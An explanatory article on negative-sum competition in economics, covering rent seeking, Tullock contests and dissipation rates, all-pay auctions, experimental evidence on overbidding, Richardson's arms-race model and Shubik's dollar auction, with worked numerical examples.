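# Negative-sum competition: when rivals' efforts cancel out, and when markets still work

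## What makes a competition negative-sum?

In economics and game theory, a contest is a competition in which each rival puts in effort that it does not get back, and more effort brings a better chance of winning or a larger share of the prize. Effort includes anything used up in competing, such as money, time, labour or equipment. The prize may be cash, a customer, a post, a rank or a legal right. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists settings where economists use the model, including advertising, lobbying, litigation, patent races, elections, sport and war. In all of them, one side's effort lowers the other side's chances. When both sides increase their effort, the increases can cancel out while the prize stays the same. The competition is then negative-sum, because the rivals end up with less in total than if they had divided the same prize without the effort.

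### A prize of 100

Two firms divide a prize worth 100. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spend nothing or 30. If they spend the same amount, each gets half the prize. If only one spends, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Nobody refunds the spending, so the net payoffs are these:

| | B spends 0 | B spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 0** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 60 |
| **A spends 30** | A 60, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

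If B spends nothing, A ends with 60 by spending 30 and 50 by holding back. If B spends 30, A ends with 20 by spending the same amount and 10 by holding back. Spending leaves A 10 better off either way, because it costs 30 and raises A's share of the prize by 40 (from 50 to 90, or from 10 to 50). The same is true for B. Both firms would still spend at any cost below 40, but neither would at a cost of 45.

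So both firms spend, and both end with 20. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A firm that stopped spending would drop to 10. Yet both firms would prefer the top left corner, where each gets 50. Moving there from 20/20 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from 20/20 to 60/10 would not be one, even though the total rises from 40 to 70, because one firm loses 10.

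Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, in which a player who defects alone gets the most, followed by two who cooperate, then two who defect, and finally one who cooperates alone. In the table above, those payoffs are 60, 50, 20 and 10. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row, and the players did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash replied that this revealed little about a game played once. The table describes a single round between firms that cannot make a binding agreement, and the argument for spending depends on that description being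 accurate.

### Less than what, and for whom?

Dividing the 100 is zero-sum on its own, because one firm gains only what the other loses. The spending makes the game negative-sum, since it reduces the total to 70 or 40. A positive-sum interaction leaves the parties with more in total. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and they swap.

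A contest can be negative-sum even when every entrant gains by entering. Both firms in the game end with 20, which is better than walking away with nothing but worse than dividing the prize peacefully. The fact that many firms choose to enter therefore doesn't show that the contest benefits them as a group. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) makes this point about lobbying. Each lobbyist responds rationally to a positive expected gain, but the time and resources had productive uses elsewhere, so society ends up poorer.

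The definition also counts only the rivals. Suppose the firms' joint spending of 60 had gone into better products, and customers gained 80 from them. The rivals would still hold 40 instead of 100, so the contest would still be negative-sum for them, but everyone together would have 120. A good deal of the disagreement about wasteful competition is really about the size of that outside gain. (Some of it can be a mere shift of money, as when a price cut takes from sellers what it saves their existing customers. Economists call an effect of this kind, which works only through prices, a pecuniary externality.)

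### Transfers and resource costs

A transfer moves something from one holder to another, while a resource cost uses up something that could have served another purpose. The two look alike to the person who pays, which is one reason economists took so long to separate them in this area.

A classroom game shows the difference between losing money and wasting resources. In *Rent-Seek and You Will Find*, the political scientist Michael Munger describes offering students $100 for the highest sealed bid, on the condition that he keeps every bid, including the losing ones. Munger sometimes makes $50 or more after paying the prize, which means the students together paid at least $150 for $100. The students lose money, but almost nothing is wasted, because Munger receives what they lose. He compares the bids to the lobbying offices on K Street in Washington. Lobbyists face similar incentives, but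 their bids consist largely of buildings and the working days of educated people, which are used up rather than transferred to someone else.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, uses theft to distinguish transfers from resource costs. The stolen goods are a transfer from victim to thief, while the thief's labour and the victim's precautions are resource costs. Hillman and Long add that thieves put in their effort before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the loss comes before the redistribution. A writer for the Independent Institute objects that buying locks is not obviously wasteful, since sensible precautions cost less than posting police at every house day and night. This is right as advice to a householder, but buying a lock resembles spending 30 against a rival who also spends 30. It is the best available reply, but nobody would pay for it if there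 were no thieves.

The theory of contests grew out of this accounting. Gordon Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalled that economists in the 1950s had tried to measure the harm from monopoly and found surprisingly little. One estimate for the United States in 1929 was 0.07 percent of national product. They had counted only the sales that high prices prevent, and treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to owners. Tullock asked what a firm would pay to get that profit. If a monopoly is worth $100 and driving out the competition costs $99, a firm will spend the $99. Its books will then show a profit of only $1, so the harm will look trivial. Three journals rejected his paper making this argument, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one because its ideas were supposedly well known, before the obscure *Western Economic Journal* published it in 1967.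 Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, extended the argument to charity, war and government redistribution. Wherever a transfer is likely, he argued, people will invest in getting it or preventing it.

Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent seeking" in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, where she reached much the same theory as Tullock without citing him. A rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. In an example from the reference site Econlib, an employee who earns $150,000 but would stay for $130,000 receives a rent of $20,000. Rent seeking usually means spending resources to win such income through political privilege.

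One of Krueger's cases has almost the same structure as the 100-unit game. Some governments, including India's, allocated import licences to manufacturers in proportion to their plant capacity. A firm could therefore gain by adding capacity it didn't need, even if it already had idle machines. When all firms did this, the total number of licences stayed the same and the country had more idle factories. Krueger also doubted that bribes are pure transfers, because people will collect extra qualifications and sit through unemployment in the hope of getting an official post that brings in bribes.

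Krueger estimated that controls in India created rents worth 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, and that import licences alone created rents worth about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the waste only if rivals spend that much competing for them. Krueger's model assumes they do, but the data do not establish it.

Fred Hirsch applied a related idea outside politics in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The book is about positional goods, which people value for how they compare with what others have.

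### Charlotte's grant office

In the early 1990s Munger ran a university programme that trained city and county managers in North Carolina. An official from the city of Charlotte described an office of 15 people whose only job was to find and win federal grants. Their salaries and overheads came to more than a quarter of the grant money they had won the year before.

Spending twenty-five cents to win a dollar is a good bargain for one city. But other cities were making the same calculation, and by the mid-1990s they had become better at competing for grants. A short proposal had once been enough, but Charlotte now had to do far more work and was winning less often. Munger gives a political explanation for why it kept competing, which is that whoever announces a grant takes the credit, while nobody mentions the cost of winning it. Charlotte may also have stayed in because quitting alone would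 have left it worse off. In the table's terms, it was falling from 60 towards 20, but would have fallen to 10 if it had quit alone.

This is one official's account of one city, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how much the grant system cost the country. Munger also doesn't count any benefit from the proposals helping Washington find the cities with the greatest need. If they did help, some of the expense was not wasted.

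### A test for effort that cancels out

One test is to imagine every rival cutting its effort in the same proportion. If the same rival would still win and nobody outside the contest would lose anything of value, the effort they cut was only cancelling out. In the 100-unit game, if both firms went from 30 to 15, they would still split the prize evenly, each would net 35 instead of 20, and nobody else would be affected. But if two bakeries that compete by making better bread both tried half as hard, they might keep the same customers, but those customers would be eating worse bread.

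Contest theorists formalize the first question with a property called homogeneity. A contest is homogeneous if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. Jia and colleagues note that the most popular contest formula, in which the odds depend on the ratio of efforts, has this property.

When contestants have head starts, cutting everyone's effort by the same proportion can change the odds. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) shows this with a small example, which works like a raffle. Each of three contestants holds one free ticket and receives another for every unit of effort. With efforts of 4, 2 and 0, the leader holds 5 of the 9 tickets. If all the efforts are halved, the leader holds 3 of 6, and the leader's chance of winning falls from about 56 percent to 50. Whether that matters depends on how well each contestant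 would use the prize. If they would all use it equally well, the shift in the odds is just another transfer.

If cutting everyone's effort by the same proportion would change the results, the effort may be useful because it helps select the better candidate. This test helps us judge the level of effort, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to hold the contest at all. For example, if all the violinists competing for one seat in an orchestra practised half as many hours, the same player might well win, which suggests that the other half was wasted. But the orchestra would still need some practice and auditions, because with no effort at all it would have nothing to choose by.

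A second difficulty is that competing can have useful by-products. The violinists who lose still play better than they did before, and other audiences will hear them. The question about outsiders covers this benefit in principle, but only if whoever applies the test thinks to count those audiences.

### A spectrum of competition

In *Productive and unproductive competition*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) account for such side effects by sorting contests according to the ratio w = T/V, where V is what winning is worth to the winner and T is what it is worth to society.

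| w | Type of competition | Examples from Guerra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Destructive | Crime; lobbying for inefficient special-interest laws |
| 0 | Unproductive | Land disputes; lawsuits, leaving aside deterrence and fairness |
| Between 0 and 1 | Semi-productive | Political campaigns; advertising |
| 1 | Productive | Research whose winner captures its full social value |
| Above 1 | Super-productive | Markets in which buyers keep part of the gain |

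The 100-unit game sits at zero because the prize already exists and giving it to either firm creates nothing. Other cases are harder to place. Guerra and colleagues say they list advertising only as an illustration, since economists have long disputed whether it informs buyers or wastes money. Any placement depends on an estimate of T that may be very rough.

A high w does not guarantee the right amount of effort, either. In the model, two rivals compete for a discovery that neither may make. The discovery is worth the same to society whoever makes it, but each rival cares only about making it itself. When a firm tries harder, part of its added chance of winning comes from the other firm's chance, and that part benefits no one else. As a result, the rivals put in too much effort at every w up to 1 and over some range above 1.

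The point at which firms switch from spending too much to spending too little depends on how likely they all are to fail. If two firms each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and there is a one-in-three chance that neither does, the switch comes at w = 2, when the discovery is worth twice as much to society as to the winner. The firms overspend when w is lower and spend too little when it is higher, because so much of the benefit then goes to people who are not paying for the research.

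## How much of a fixed prize do rivals spend to win it?

In the 100-unit game each firm could spend either nothing or 30, so the rules limited the total to 60. Real rivals can usually spend any amount. The standard model for that case comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 paper *Efficient Rent Seeking*. Economists summarize its predictions as a dissipation rate, the rivals' total spending divided by the value of the prize. Dissipation is partial when the rate is below 100 percent, full at 100 percent and excess above that.

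### Tullock's contest

In the model, n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an effort x, measured in the same currency as the prize, without seeing what the others choose. A rival's chance of winning is its effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all the rivals' efforts, each raised to r. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning.

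For any one rival, let S stand for the others' efforts, each raised to the power r and added up. The rival's average gain is the prize times its chance of winning, minus what it spends:

V · xʳ/(xʳ + S) − x

Spending more makes sense as long as another unit of effort adds more than one unit to the expected prize. The best choice is the point where it adds exactly one:

V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · S/(xʳ + S)² = 1

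The rivals are identical, so suppose they all spend the same. Then S equals (n − 1)xʳ, and the left-hand side simplifies to r(n − 1)V/(n²x). Setting this equal to 1 gives

effort of each rival = r(n − 1)V/n²

total effort = r(n − 1)V/n

With a prize of 100 and r = 1, two rivals spend 25 each. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each nets 25 on average instead of the 50 it would get from a peaceful split. Neither can gain by changing only its own spending, since raising it to 30 would net about 24.5 and cutting it to 20 would net about 24.4. Ten rivals spend only 9 each, but they spend 90 in total, and each nets 1 on average.

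Unlike the firms in the 100-unit game, these rivals have no choice that is best whatever the other does. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that a rival's best reply first rises and then falls as the other side spends more. For a prize of 100 and r = 1, the best reply to an effort of 4 is 16, and the best reply to 25 is 25. The best reply to 64 is 16 again, because spending more would raise the chance of winning by too little to cover the extra spending. The best reply to 100 is to stay out.

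### How decisive effort is

The higher the power r, the more a lead in effort raises a rival's chance of winning. If r is 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is random. The table shows two rivals competing for a prize of 100.

| r | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort | Each spends | Total | Each nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
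| 2 | 80% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 89% | 75 (formula) | 150 (formula) | −25 (formula) |

The bottom row can't be right, because two people would not each spend 75 for an even chance of 100 when they could spend nothing. The derivation shows that small changes in effort don't help at that point, but it leaves out the option of spending zero. The same problem occurs whenever r is above n/(n − 1), because the average net gain is then negative. This limit is 2 for two rivals but only about 1.11 for ten.

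Staying out isn't an equilibrium either, because if one rival spent nothing, the other could win with a token effort. For years, researchers thought that rivals' total spending could really reach the formula's 150, more than the prize was worth. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed that the rivals instead choose their effort at random (a mixed strategy), with probabilities that leave the opponent no better option.

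Their proof that average spending can't exceed the prize works for every value of r. Each rival can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so in equilibrium neither expects a loss. Since somebody always wins, the two expected gains add up to the prize minus the expected total effort. That sum can't be negative, so the expected total effort is at most the prize.

Baye and colleagues solve a case small enough to check by hand. The prize is 3, r is 3, and each of two rivals can spend 0, 1 or 2. In equilibrium, each rival spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Their joint spending averages about 2.57, or 86 percent of the prize. When rivals can choose from a finer range of amounts, this share gets closer to 100 percent.

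Even so, there is a 9 in 49 chance, or about 18 percent, that both rivals in this example spend 2, for a total of 4. So total spending can exceed the prize in a particular contest, which is realised overspending, even though expected overspending is impossible between rivals who calculate correctly. One such contest therefore doesn't prove that anyone miscalculated. Bad luck could explain the losses that Munger's students made in his classroom game, but it could not explain a long run of such losses.

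### When the highest spender always wins

Munger's game is an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bid wins for certain. Tullock's contest becomes one as r grows without limit. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) explains why no fixed bids can be an equilibrium. If two rivals bid the same, either can win outright by bidding slightly more. If one bids more than the other, the loser should drop to zero, and then the winner should cut its bid too.

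With two rivals and a prize of 100, each rival in equilibrium picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against such an opponent, a bid of 40 wins 40 percent of the time, so it brings in 40 on average and costs 40. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even on average, so no bid in that range is better than another, and each rival expects to net zero. Bids average 50, so the two rivals together spend an expected 100, the full value of the prize (full dissipation).

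Adding rivals to an all-pay auction doesn't change the expected total spending. With n rivals competing for a prize worth 100, each spends 100/n on average. If there are ten, each bids less than 0.2 half the time and occasionally bids a great deal. Some rivals may stay out completely, but the others' bids still add up to 100 on average.

Realised spending is another matter. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculate that total bids exceed the prize with a probability of 0.50 when there are two bidders, falling to 0.44 as the number of bidders grows without limit. (All of this assumes that each side bids once. Auctions in which bidders can keep raising have their own dynamics.)

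### Free entry and unlimited search

Posner derived full dissipation without assuming that the highest spender wins. He argued that getting a monopoly is itself a competitive business. If the people seeking it spent less in total than it was worth, newcomers could profit by joining them, and would keep doing so until that profit disappeared. Hillman and Samet observe that this let economists infer the social cost directly from the size of the rent, without collecting hard-to-find data on what each lobbyist spent.

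In the raffle model, ten rivals spend only 90 of the 100. Corchón adds a choice between entering the contest and earning a fixed amount in productive work. If that work pays 1, exactly ten people enter, because the tenth entrant nets 1 and an eleventh would net less. They spend 90 on the contest and give up ten incomes of 1, so the full cost is 100. Posner's total is right in this case, but a tenth of it is forgone income, which wouldn't be recorded as spending.

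The argument's weak point is its assumption that anyone can enter the contest. The economist Franklin Fisher objected in 1985 that real contests for political favours may not be open to everyone. Useful connections take years to build, and established firms have a head start. Hillman and Samet reply that two rivals are enough for full dissipation if the highest spender wins. This requires officials to reliably reward whoever spends more, which is a strong assumption about politics.

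Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, find full dissipation, meaning that rivals' expected spending adds up to the value of the prize, in a contest where they don't choose their effort directly. Each player searches for a good result, as a firm does when it builds prototypes for a sponsor, and pays a fixed cost for every attempt. The best result wins. In the symmetric equilibrium, every player keeps trying until a result passes a common cutoff. Suppose the prize is 100 and each attempt costs 2. With two players, the cutoff is the top 4 percent of possible results, so each player makes 25 attempts on average and spends 50. With ten players, the cutoff is the top 20 percent, so each makes five attempts on average and spends 10. The expected total is 100 in both cases.

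The total also doesn't depend on the distribution of results, so it is the same whether good results are rare or common, and however much better the best ones are. A result that only just passes the cutoff would lose to every rival, since they also accept nothing below it, so stopping there is worth nothing. The cutoff is the point where stopping and continuing are equally good, so continuing is worth nothing too, which means the expected cost of searching equals the expected winnings.

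This result depends on players being able to search for as long as they like. If each could make only a few attempts, sometimes nobody would reach the cutoff and a mediocre result would win, so the players would make some profit. A prize for last place also leaves them some profit. Two players competing for 80 and 20 instead of 100 and nothing spend 60 in total, because each can get 20 without searching.

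### What keeps spending down

In the raffle for a prize of 100, the two rivals spend 50 in total. This is a convenient baseline for seeing what changes total spending.

Rivals spend less of the prize when they are unequal. Suppose the prize is 100 and a unit of effort costs one rival 1 and the other 3. By Corchón's formulas, the rival with the lower cost buys three times as much effort and wins 75 percent of the time. Each side spends 18.75, so the total falls to 37.5. The weaker side holds back because it will probably lose, which lets the stronger side hold back too. The stronger rival nets 56.25, more than the 50 it would get from an equal split, so it has no reason to want the contest to end. The contest is still negative-sum, since together the two net 62.5 instead of 100.

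Rising costs have a larger effect. If doubling one's effort quadruples its cost, the two rivals spend 12.5 each, or 25 in total. Each rival adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. The earlier units cost less than that, and the rival keeps the difference. The full dissipation Posner described requires that rivals can expand their effort without it becoming more expensive per unit. That is plausible for hiring ordinary lawyers, but not for hiring the few people who know the minister.

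Risk aversion usually lowers spending too, because a contest with one winner is a gamble and cautious people pay less for gambles. Hillman and Samet show this for the all-pay auction, where they find that a minimum bid, which makes some people stay out, has a similar effect. But theorists have constructed contests in which risk aversion raises effort.

The number of rivals affects total spending in the raffle but not in the all-pay auction. In a raffle, two equal rivals together spend 50 percent of the prize's value, and adding more rivals can't raise the total above 100 percent.

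### The Tullock paradox

Krueger estimated that the rents from import licences in Turkey were about 15 percent of national product. If competition dissipated those rents fully, firms would have used up resources worth that much pursuing the licences. Recorded spending on lobbying is rarely near that scale, and it tends to be tiny compared with the subsidies, tariffs and contracts at stake. Economists call this gap the Tullock paradox.

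Some of the gap may come from costs that the records leave out. In *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) use "observed rent dissipation" to mean the total costs of rent seeking relative to the rent. That total includes the losers' spending. In a raffle with ten equal rivals, records of the winner alone would show 9 spent on a prize of 100, although the ten together spent 90. The total also includes effort that isn't recorded as lobbying, such as the idle factories Krueger described in India.

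If the spending really is small, we can use the models to calculate how far conditions must be from the baseline. Suppose it comes to 1 percent of the rent. With two equal rivals, r would have to be 0.02, so a side that doubled its effort would raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 50.3 percent. If inequality were the only cause, effort would have to cost one side roughly 200 times as much as the other. Rising costs of the kind described above only halve the total. None of these conditions seems likely to explain such a gap by itself.

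Free riding within interest groups is a more promising explanation. Suppose fifty firms would each gain 2 from a tariff and fifty others would each lose 2, so that each side has 100 at stake. If contributions are voluntary, each firm weighs the cost of its contribution against its own 2 and ignores the benefit to its allies. In Corchón's model of contests between groups, with effort at a constant cost, each side then spends only as much as a single rival would spend on a prize of 2. Each side spends 0.5, so together they spend 1 percent of the 100 at stake. Spending is this low even though the contest is as decisive as before and the two sides are equally strong.

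Groups that can punish members for not paying would spend far more, up to 25 a side. If the explanation is right, lobbying should take up a larger share of the rent where one large firm would receive most of it or where a trade association can enforce its dues.

### When effort makes the prize bigger

In all these contests, effort only decides who wins. In other contests, it may also make the prize larger, as when firms competing for a market also develop it. Tai-Yeong Chung showed in 1996 that even then, rivals put in too much effort.

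As in Guerra and colleagues' model, this happens because part of what a rival gains by trying harder comes from the others. Suppose the prize equals 20 times the square root of total effort, and each rival's share is proportional to its effort. The rivals' combined gain is largest when their total effort is 100, which creates a prize of 200 and leaves them 100 after subtracting their effort. Two rivals acting separately put in a total of 225, which raises the prize to 300 but leaves them only 75. Ten rivals put in a total of 361 for a prize of 380, which leaves them 19.

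More generally, each rival responds to a mix of the marginal return to effort (what more effort adds to the prize) and the average return (the prize per unit of effort). When effort has diminishing returns, the average return is higher than the marginal return, so rivals keep adding effort after it stops benefiting the group, as happens in overfishing.

In Corchón's version of the model, part of the prize is fixed and part grows with effort. Suppose the prize is 100 plus half of the rivals' total effort. Two rivals now spend 50 each instead of 25, and the prize rises to 150. After subtracting what they spent, they have 50 between them, the same as when effort added nothing to the prize. But the extra effort may still be worthwhile if customers gain from it.

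### Contests in the laboratory

Effort is hard to observe outside the laboratory, so most direct tests of these models are experiments. In a typical experiment, each subject receives experimental currency and decides how much to spend on a contest against one or more others. A computer picks the winner using the odds from Tullock's formula. The subjects play again, often for 20 or 30 rounds and with new opponents, then exchange their earnings for cash.

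Edward Millner and Michael Pratt reported the first experiment of this kind in 1989, with pairs of subjects competing for $8. When r was 1, subjects spent an average of $2.24 each, compared with $2 in equilibrium, so a pair's combined spending averaged 56 percent of the prize instead of 50. When r was 3, it averaged 84 percent. Millner and Pratt compared this with the formula's 150 percent and rejected the theory. But Baye and colleagues calculated that the correct prediction was between 97.5 and 100 percent, so spending was slightly below equilibrium and much closer to it than it had seemed.

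Later experiments found much more overspending. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of raffle-type contests between equal rivals. Subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent.

Rivals can spend more than the equilibrium amount and still spend less than the prize is worth. If spending is 72 percent above equilibrium, two rivals together spend 86 percent of the prize instead of 50 percent, and four spend 129 percent instead of 75 percent. One experiment in the survey found that spending exceeded equilibrium by 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. On those figures, the groups of nine spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

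Overspending also depends on the contest's format. Besides Tullock's format, *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) covers the all-pay auction and the rank-order tournament, where the best performance wins and performance depends on both effort and luck. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024), which draws on that survey and later work, reports that overspending is generally lower in tournaments. In all-pay auctions, it is common with three or more players but not necessarily with two. Subjects in those auctions also tend to bid either very little or a lot, whereas the two-player equilibrium spreads bids evenly.

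#### Why subjects overspend

Much of the overspending could be error. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, and equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Subjects who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. People choosing at random would have averaged 30 and 20. The two studies in the survey without significant overspending also had low spending limits. Varying the limit doesn't isolate error perfectly, because people with more money may spend it more freely.

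Mistakes also cost subjects little in this game. If the prize is 120 and the other three players spend 22.5 each, a subject who spends 45 nets 3 on average, compared with 7.5 for spending 22.5. Each round's result is mostly luck, so subjects take a long time to notice the loss. When experimenters divide the prize in proportion to effort instead of drawing a winner, spending moves closer to equilibrium.

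Wrong guesses about opponents can't fully explain overspending. Some subjects spend more than a quarter of the prize, which no belief about their opponents' spending would justify, and people also overspend in experiments where they see the opponent's effort before choosing their own. Sheremeta argues that wrong guesses can't be the cause at all, because the best reply to any mistaken guess is to spend less than the equilibrium amount. That is true with two players, but not always with four. A subject who expects the three others to spend 10 each, instead of the equilibrium 22.5, should spend 30.

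Some subjects seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of another Sheremeta experiment, subjects could spend money on a contest with a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent did. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Some who bid for the worthless prize may have been confused, or may have thought the experimenter wanted them to bid. The joy of winning would also have to be large to explain all the overspending. To produce an excess of 72 percent, it would have to be worth 72 percent of the cash prize.

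Other subjects may care about finishing ahead of their opponents, which makes an opponent's loss nearly as good as a gain of their own. In an experiment designed to measure this, 67 percent of subjects behaved as if they did. People also tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. This could explain some overspending in big groups, but it would lead to underspending in two-player contests, where subjects in experiments overspend.

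Overconfidence is a more recent possible explanation for overspending. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their own effort matters. In this model, overconfidence can push total spending above the prize, and it always increases the number of entrants. However, very overconfident players in a small group spend less.

Experience probably reduces overspending. In *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reanalysed the data from Sheremeta's 30 studies and found that the excess was about 45 percentage points higher when subjects played only once than when they played repeatedly against changing opponents. Sheremeta had found no significant difference. Chowdhury and Marini's estimate rests on seven one-shot results, all from the United States, and the data didn't allow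 them to give more weight to the more precise studies.

The experiments therefore find too much spending, while the Tullock paradox suggests too little, but the conditions are very different. Laboratory rivals are usually equal, act for themselves and spend money that the experimenter has just given them. Sheremeta reports that subjects spent less of their starting money on the contest when they had to earn it. A firm deciding whether to contribute to an industry lobby would be spending its own money, and it can hope that the other firms will pay instead.

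## Why do some races escalate instead of settling?

In the models covered so far, rivals who calculate correctly don't expect to spend more in total than the prize is worth, and in Tullock's contest the best reply to very high spending is to spend less. An arms race is a contest in which each side's effort rises in response to the other's. Some arms races settle at a stable level, while others, called runaway races, keep growing until a budget or some other outside limit stops them.

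### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, worked out the difference in the 1930s. Let x be one side's spending on arms and y the other's. Richardson assumed that x changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here k is the strength of the first side's reaction to the other's arms, and a is its restraint, meaning how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constant g stands for grievance or ambition, which would make the side arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second side has a mirror-image equation with its own numbers:

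dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first side stops changing its spending when ax = ky + g, so one more unit of y eventually raises x by k/a. Likewise, one more unit of x eventually raises y by l/b. Suppose the first side adds one unit for reasons of its own. The second side answers with l/b, the first answers that with kl/(ab), and every further exchange multiplies the response by kl/(ab) again. If this fraction is below 1, the responses die away. If it is above 1, each is bigger than the last. The race therefore settles only if

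ab > kl

which means that the product of the restraint terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms. The first side's spending then settles at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

If the two sides are identical, the condition simplifies to a > k, and each side's spending settles at g/(a − k). In the table, a = 1 and g = 10, and both sides start with no arms.

| k | Settles at | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
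|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 18 | 63 | 95 |
| 1.1 | never | 22 | 172 | 1,909 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the final level five times as high, and at 1.1 the race never settles. Yet after two years, the races with k at 0.9 and 1.1 have reached similar levels, 18 and 22. Real budget figures are noisy, so an observer at that stage would struggle to tell whether a race will settle or keep escalating.

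Strong reactions can also lead to disarmament. If k is 1.1 and g is −10 because the sides start with some goodwill, the tipping point is 100. Two sides that both start above it arm without limit, while two that both start below it disarm completely.

Richardson's equations include no prize, budget or goals. He described them as what people would do if they did not stop to think. But people who do think, one step at a time, can also escalate.

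### The dollar auction

The best-known example is a parlour game that the economist Martin Shubik published in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. The table shows the choice facing the second-highest bidder when bids rise in steps of five cents.

| Rival's bid | Own last bid | Result of quitting | Result of raising, if the rival then quits |
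|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.20 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| $0.50 | $0.45 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 |
| $1.00 | $0.95 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $3.00 | $2.95 | −$2.95 | −$2.05 |

Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, identifies two turning points. When someone answers a bid of 50 cents with 55, the two bids total more than a dollar and the auctioneer starts to profit. When someone answers a bid of $1 with $1.05, neither bidder can come out ahead, and they are now competing to lose less.

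In every row, though, raising and winning leaves the bidder 90 cents better off than quitting. The bidder adds 10 cents to what it already owes, moving from five cents below the rival to five cents above, for a chance at a dollar. Raising is worthwhile if the rival will quit more than 10 percent of the time. The money already bid is gone either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Raising at $2.95 is therefore not a mistake in itself. A person commits the sunk-cost fallacy only when money they can't get back makes them keener to continue. The dollar auction can escalate with or without the fallacy, so it's hard to tell from a high bid alone what went wrong.

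### How high should the bidding go?

Shubik conjectured that even in equilibrium the auctioneer would collect more than a dollar on average. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) shows that this is wrong when the bidders have no budget limits. In one equilibrium, once two bidders are competing, whoever is behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the bid increment and v is the value of the prize. With a one-dollar prize and five-cent increments, the probability is 90 percent. Each raise costs 10 cents and has a 10 percent chance of winning the dollar, so it breaks even on average.

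Under this rule, about 14 percent of auctions that reach a second bid end with a winning bid above $1. In about 5 percent, the two bidders together pay $3 or more. So bidders who calculate correctly can still occasionally lose heavily, just as in the all-pay auction.

The game also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which one person bids five cents and everyone else stays out because they expect that bidding would start a fight that leaves them with nothing. A range of other equilibria lies between this and the costly fight, and Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that observed escalation may be a failure to coordinate on one of the cheaper ones. In a later article, *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (2022), they find equilibria with three active bidders, in which the second-placed bidder sometimes pauses to let the third jump into the lead. Once a fight has begun, all three do better this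 way than if the third had dropped out.

A race can settle at once when the rivals know each other's budgets. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found that if two bidders each have $2.50, the first should open with 60 cents and the other should stay silent. The reasoning starts at the budget limit and works backwards. Someone who has bid $1.55 can credibly threaten to jump to $2.50, which nobody can beat, because the extra 95 cents is less than the dollar is worth. A rival who has bid less than $1.55 would have to spend at least a full dollar more to reach $2.50 first, and so gives up. A bid of $1.55 therefore effectively wins. By the same argument, so does a bid of 60 cents, because the bidder can jump to $1.55 for another 95 cents.

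*Spiteful bidding in the dollar auction* gives the general rule for the correct opening bid, which is 1 plus the remainder when b − 1 is divided by s − 1. Here b is the budget and s is the stake, both counted in bid increments. The result is very sensitive to the budget. If both bidders have $2.85, the correct opening is 95 cents, but if both have $2.90, it is five cents. Real rivals seldom know each other's resources that precisely.

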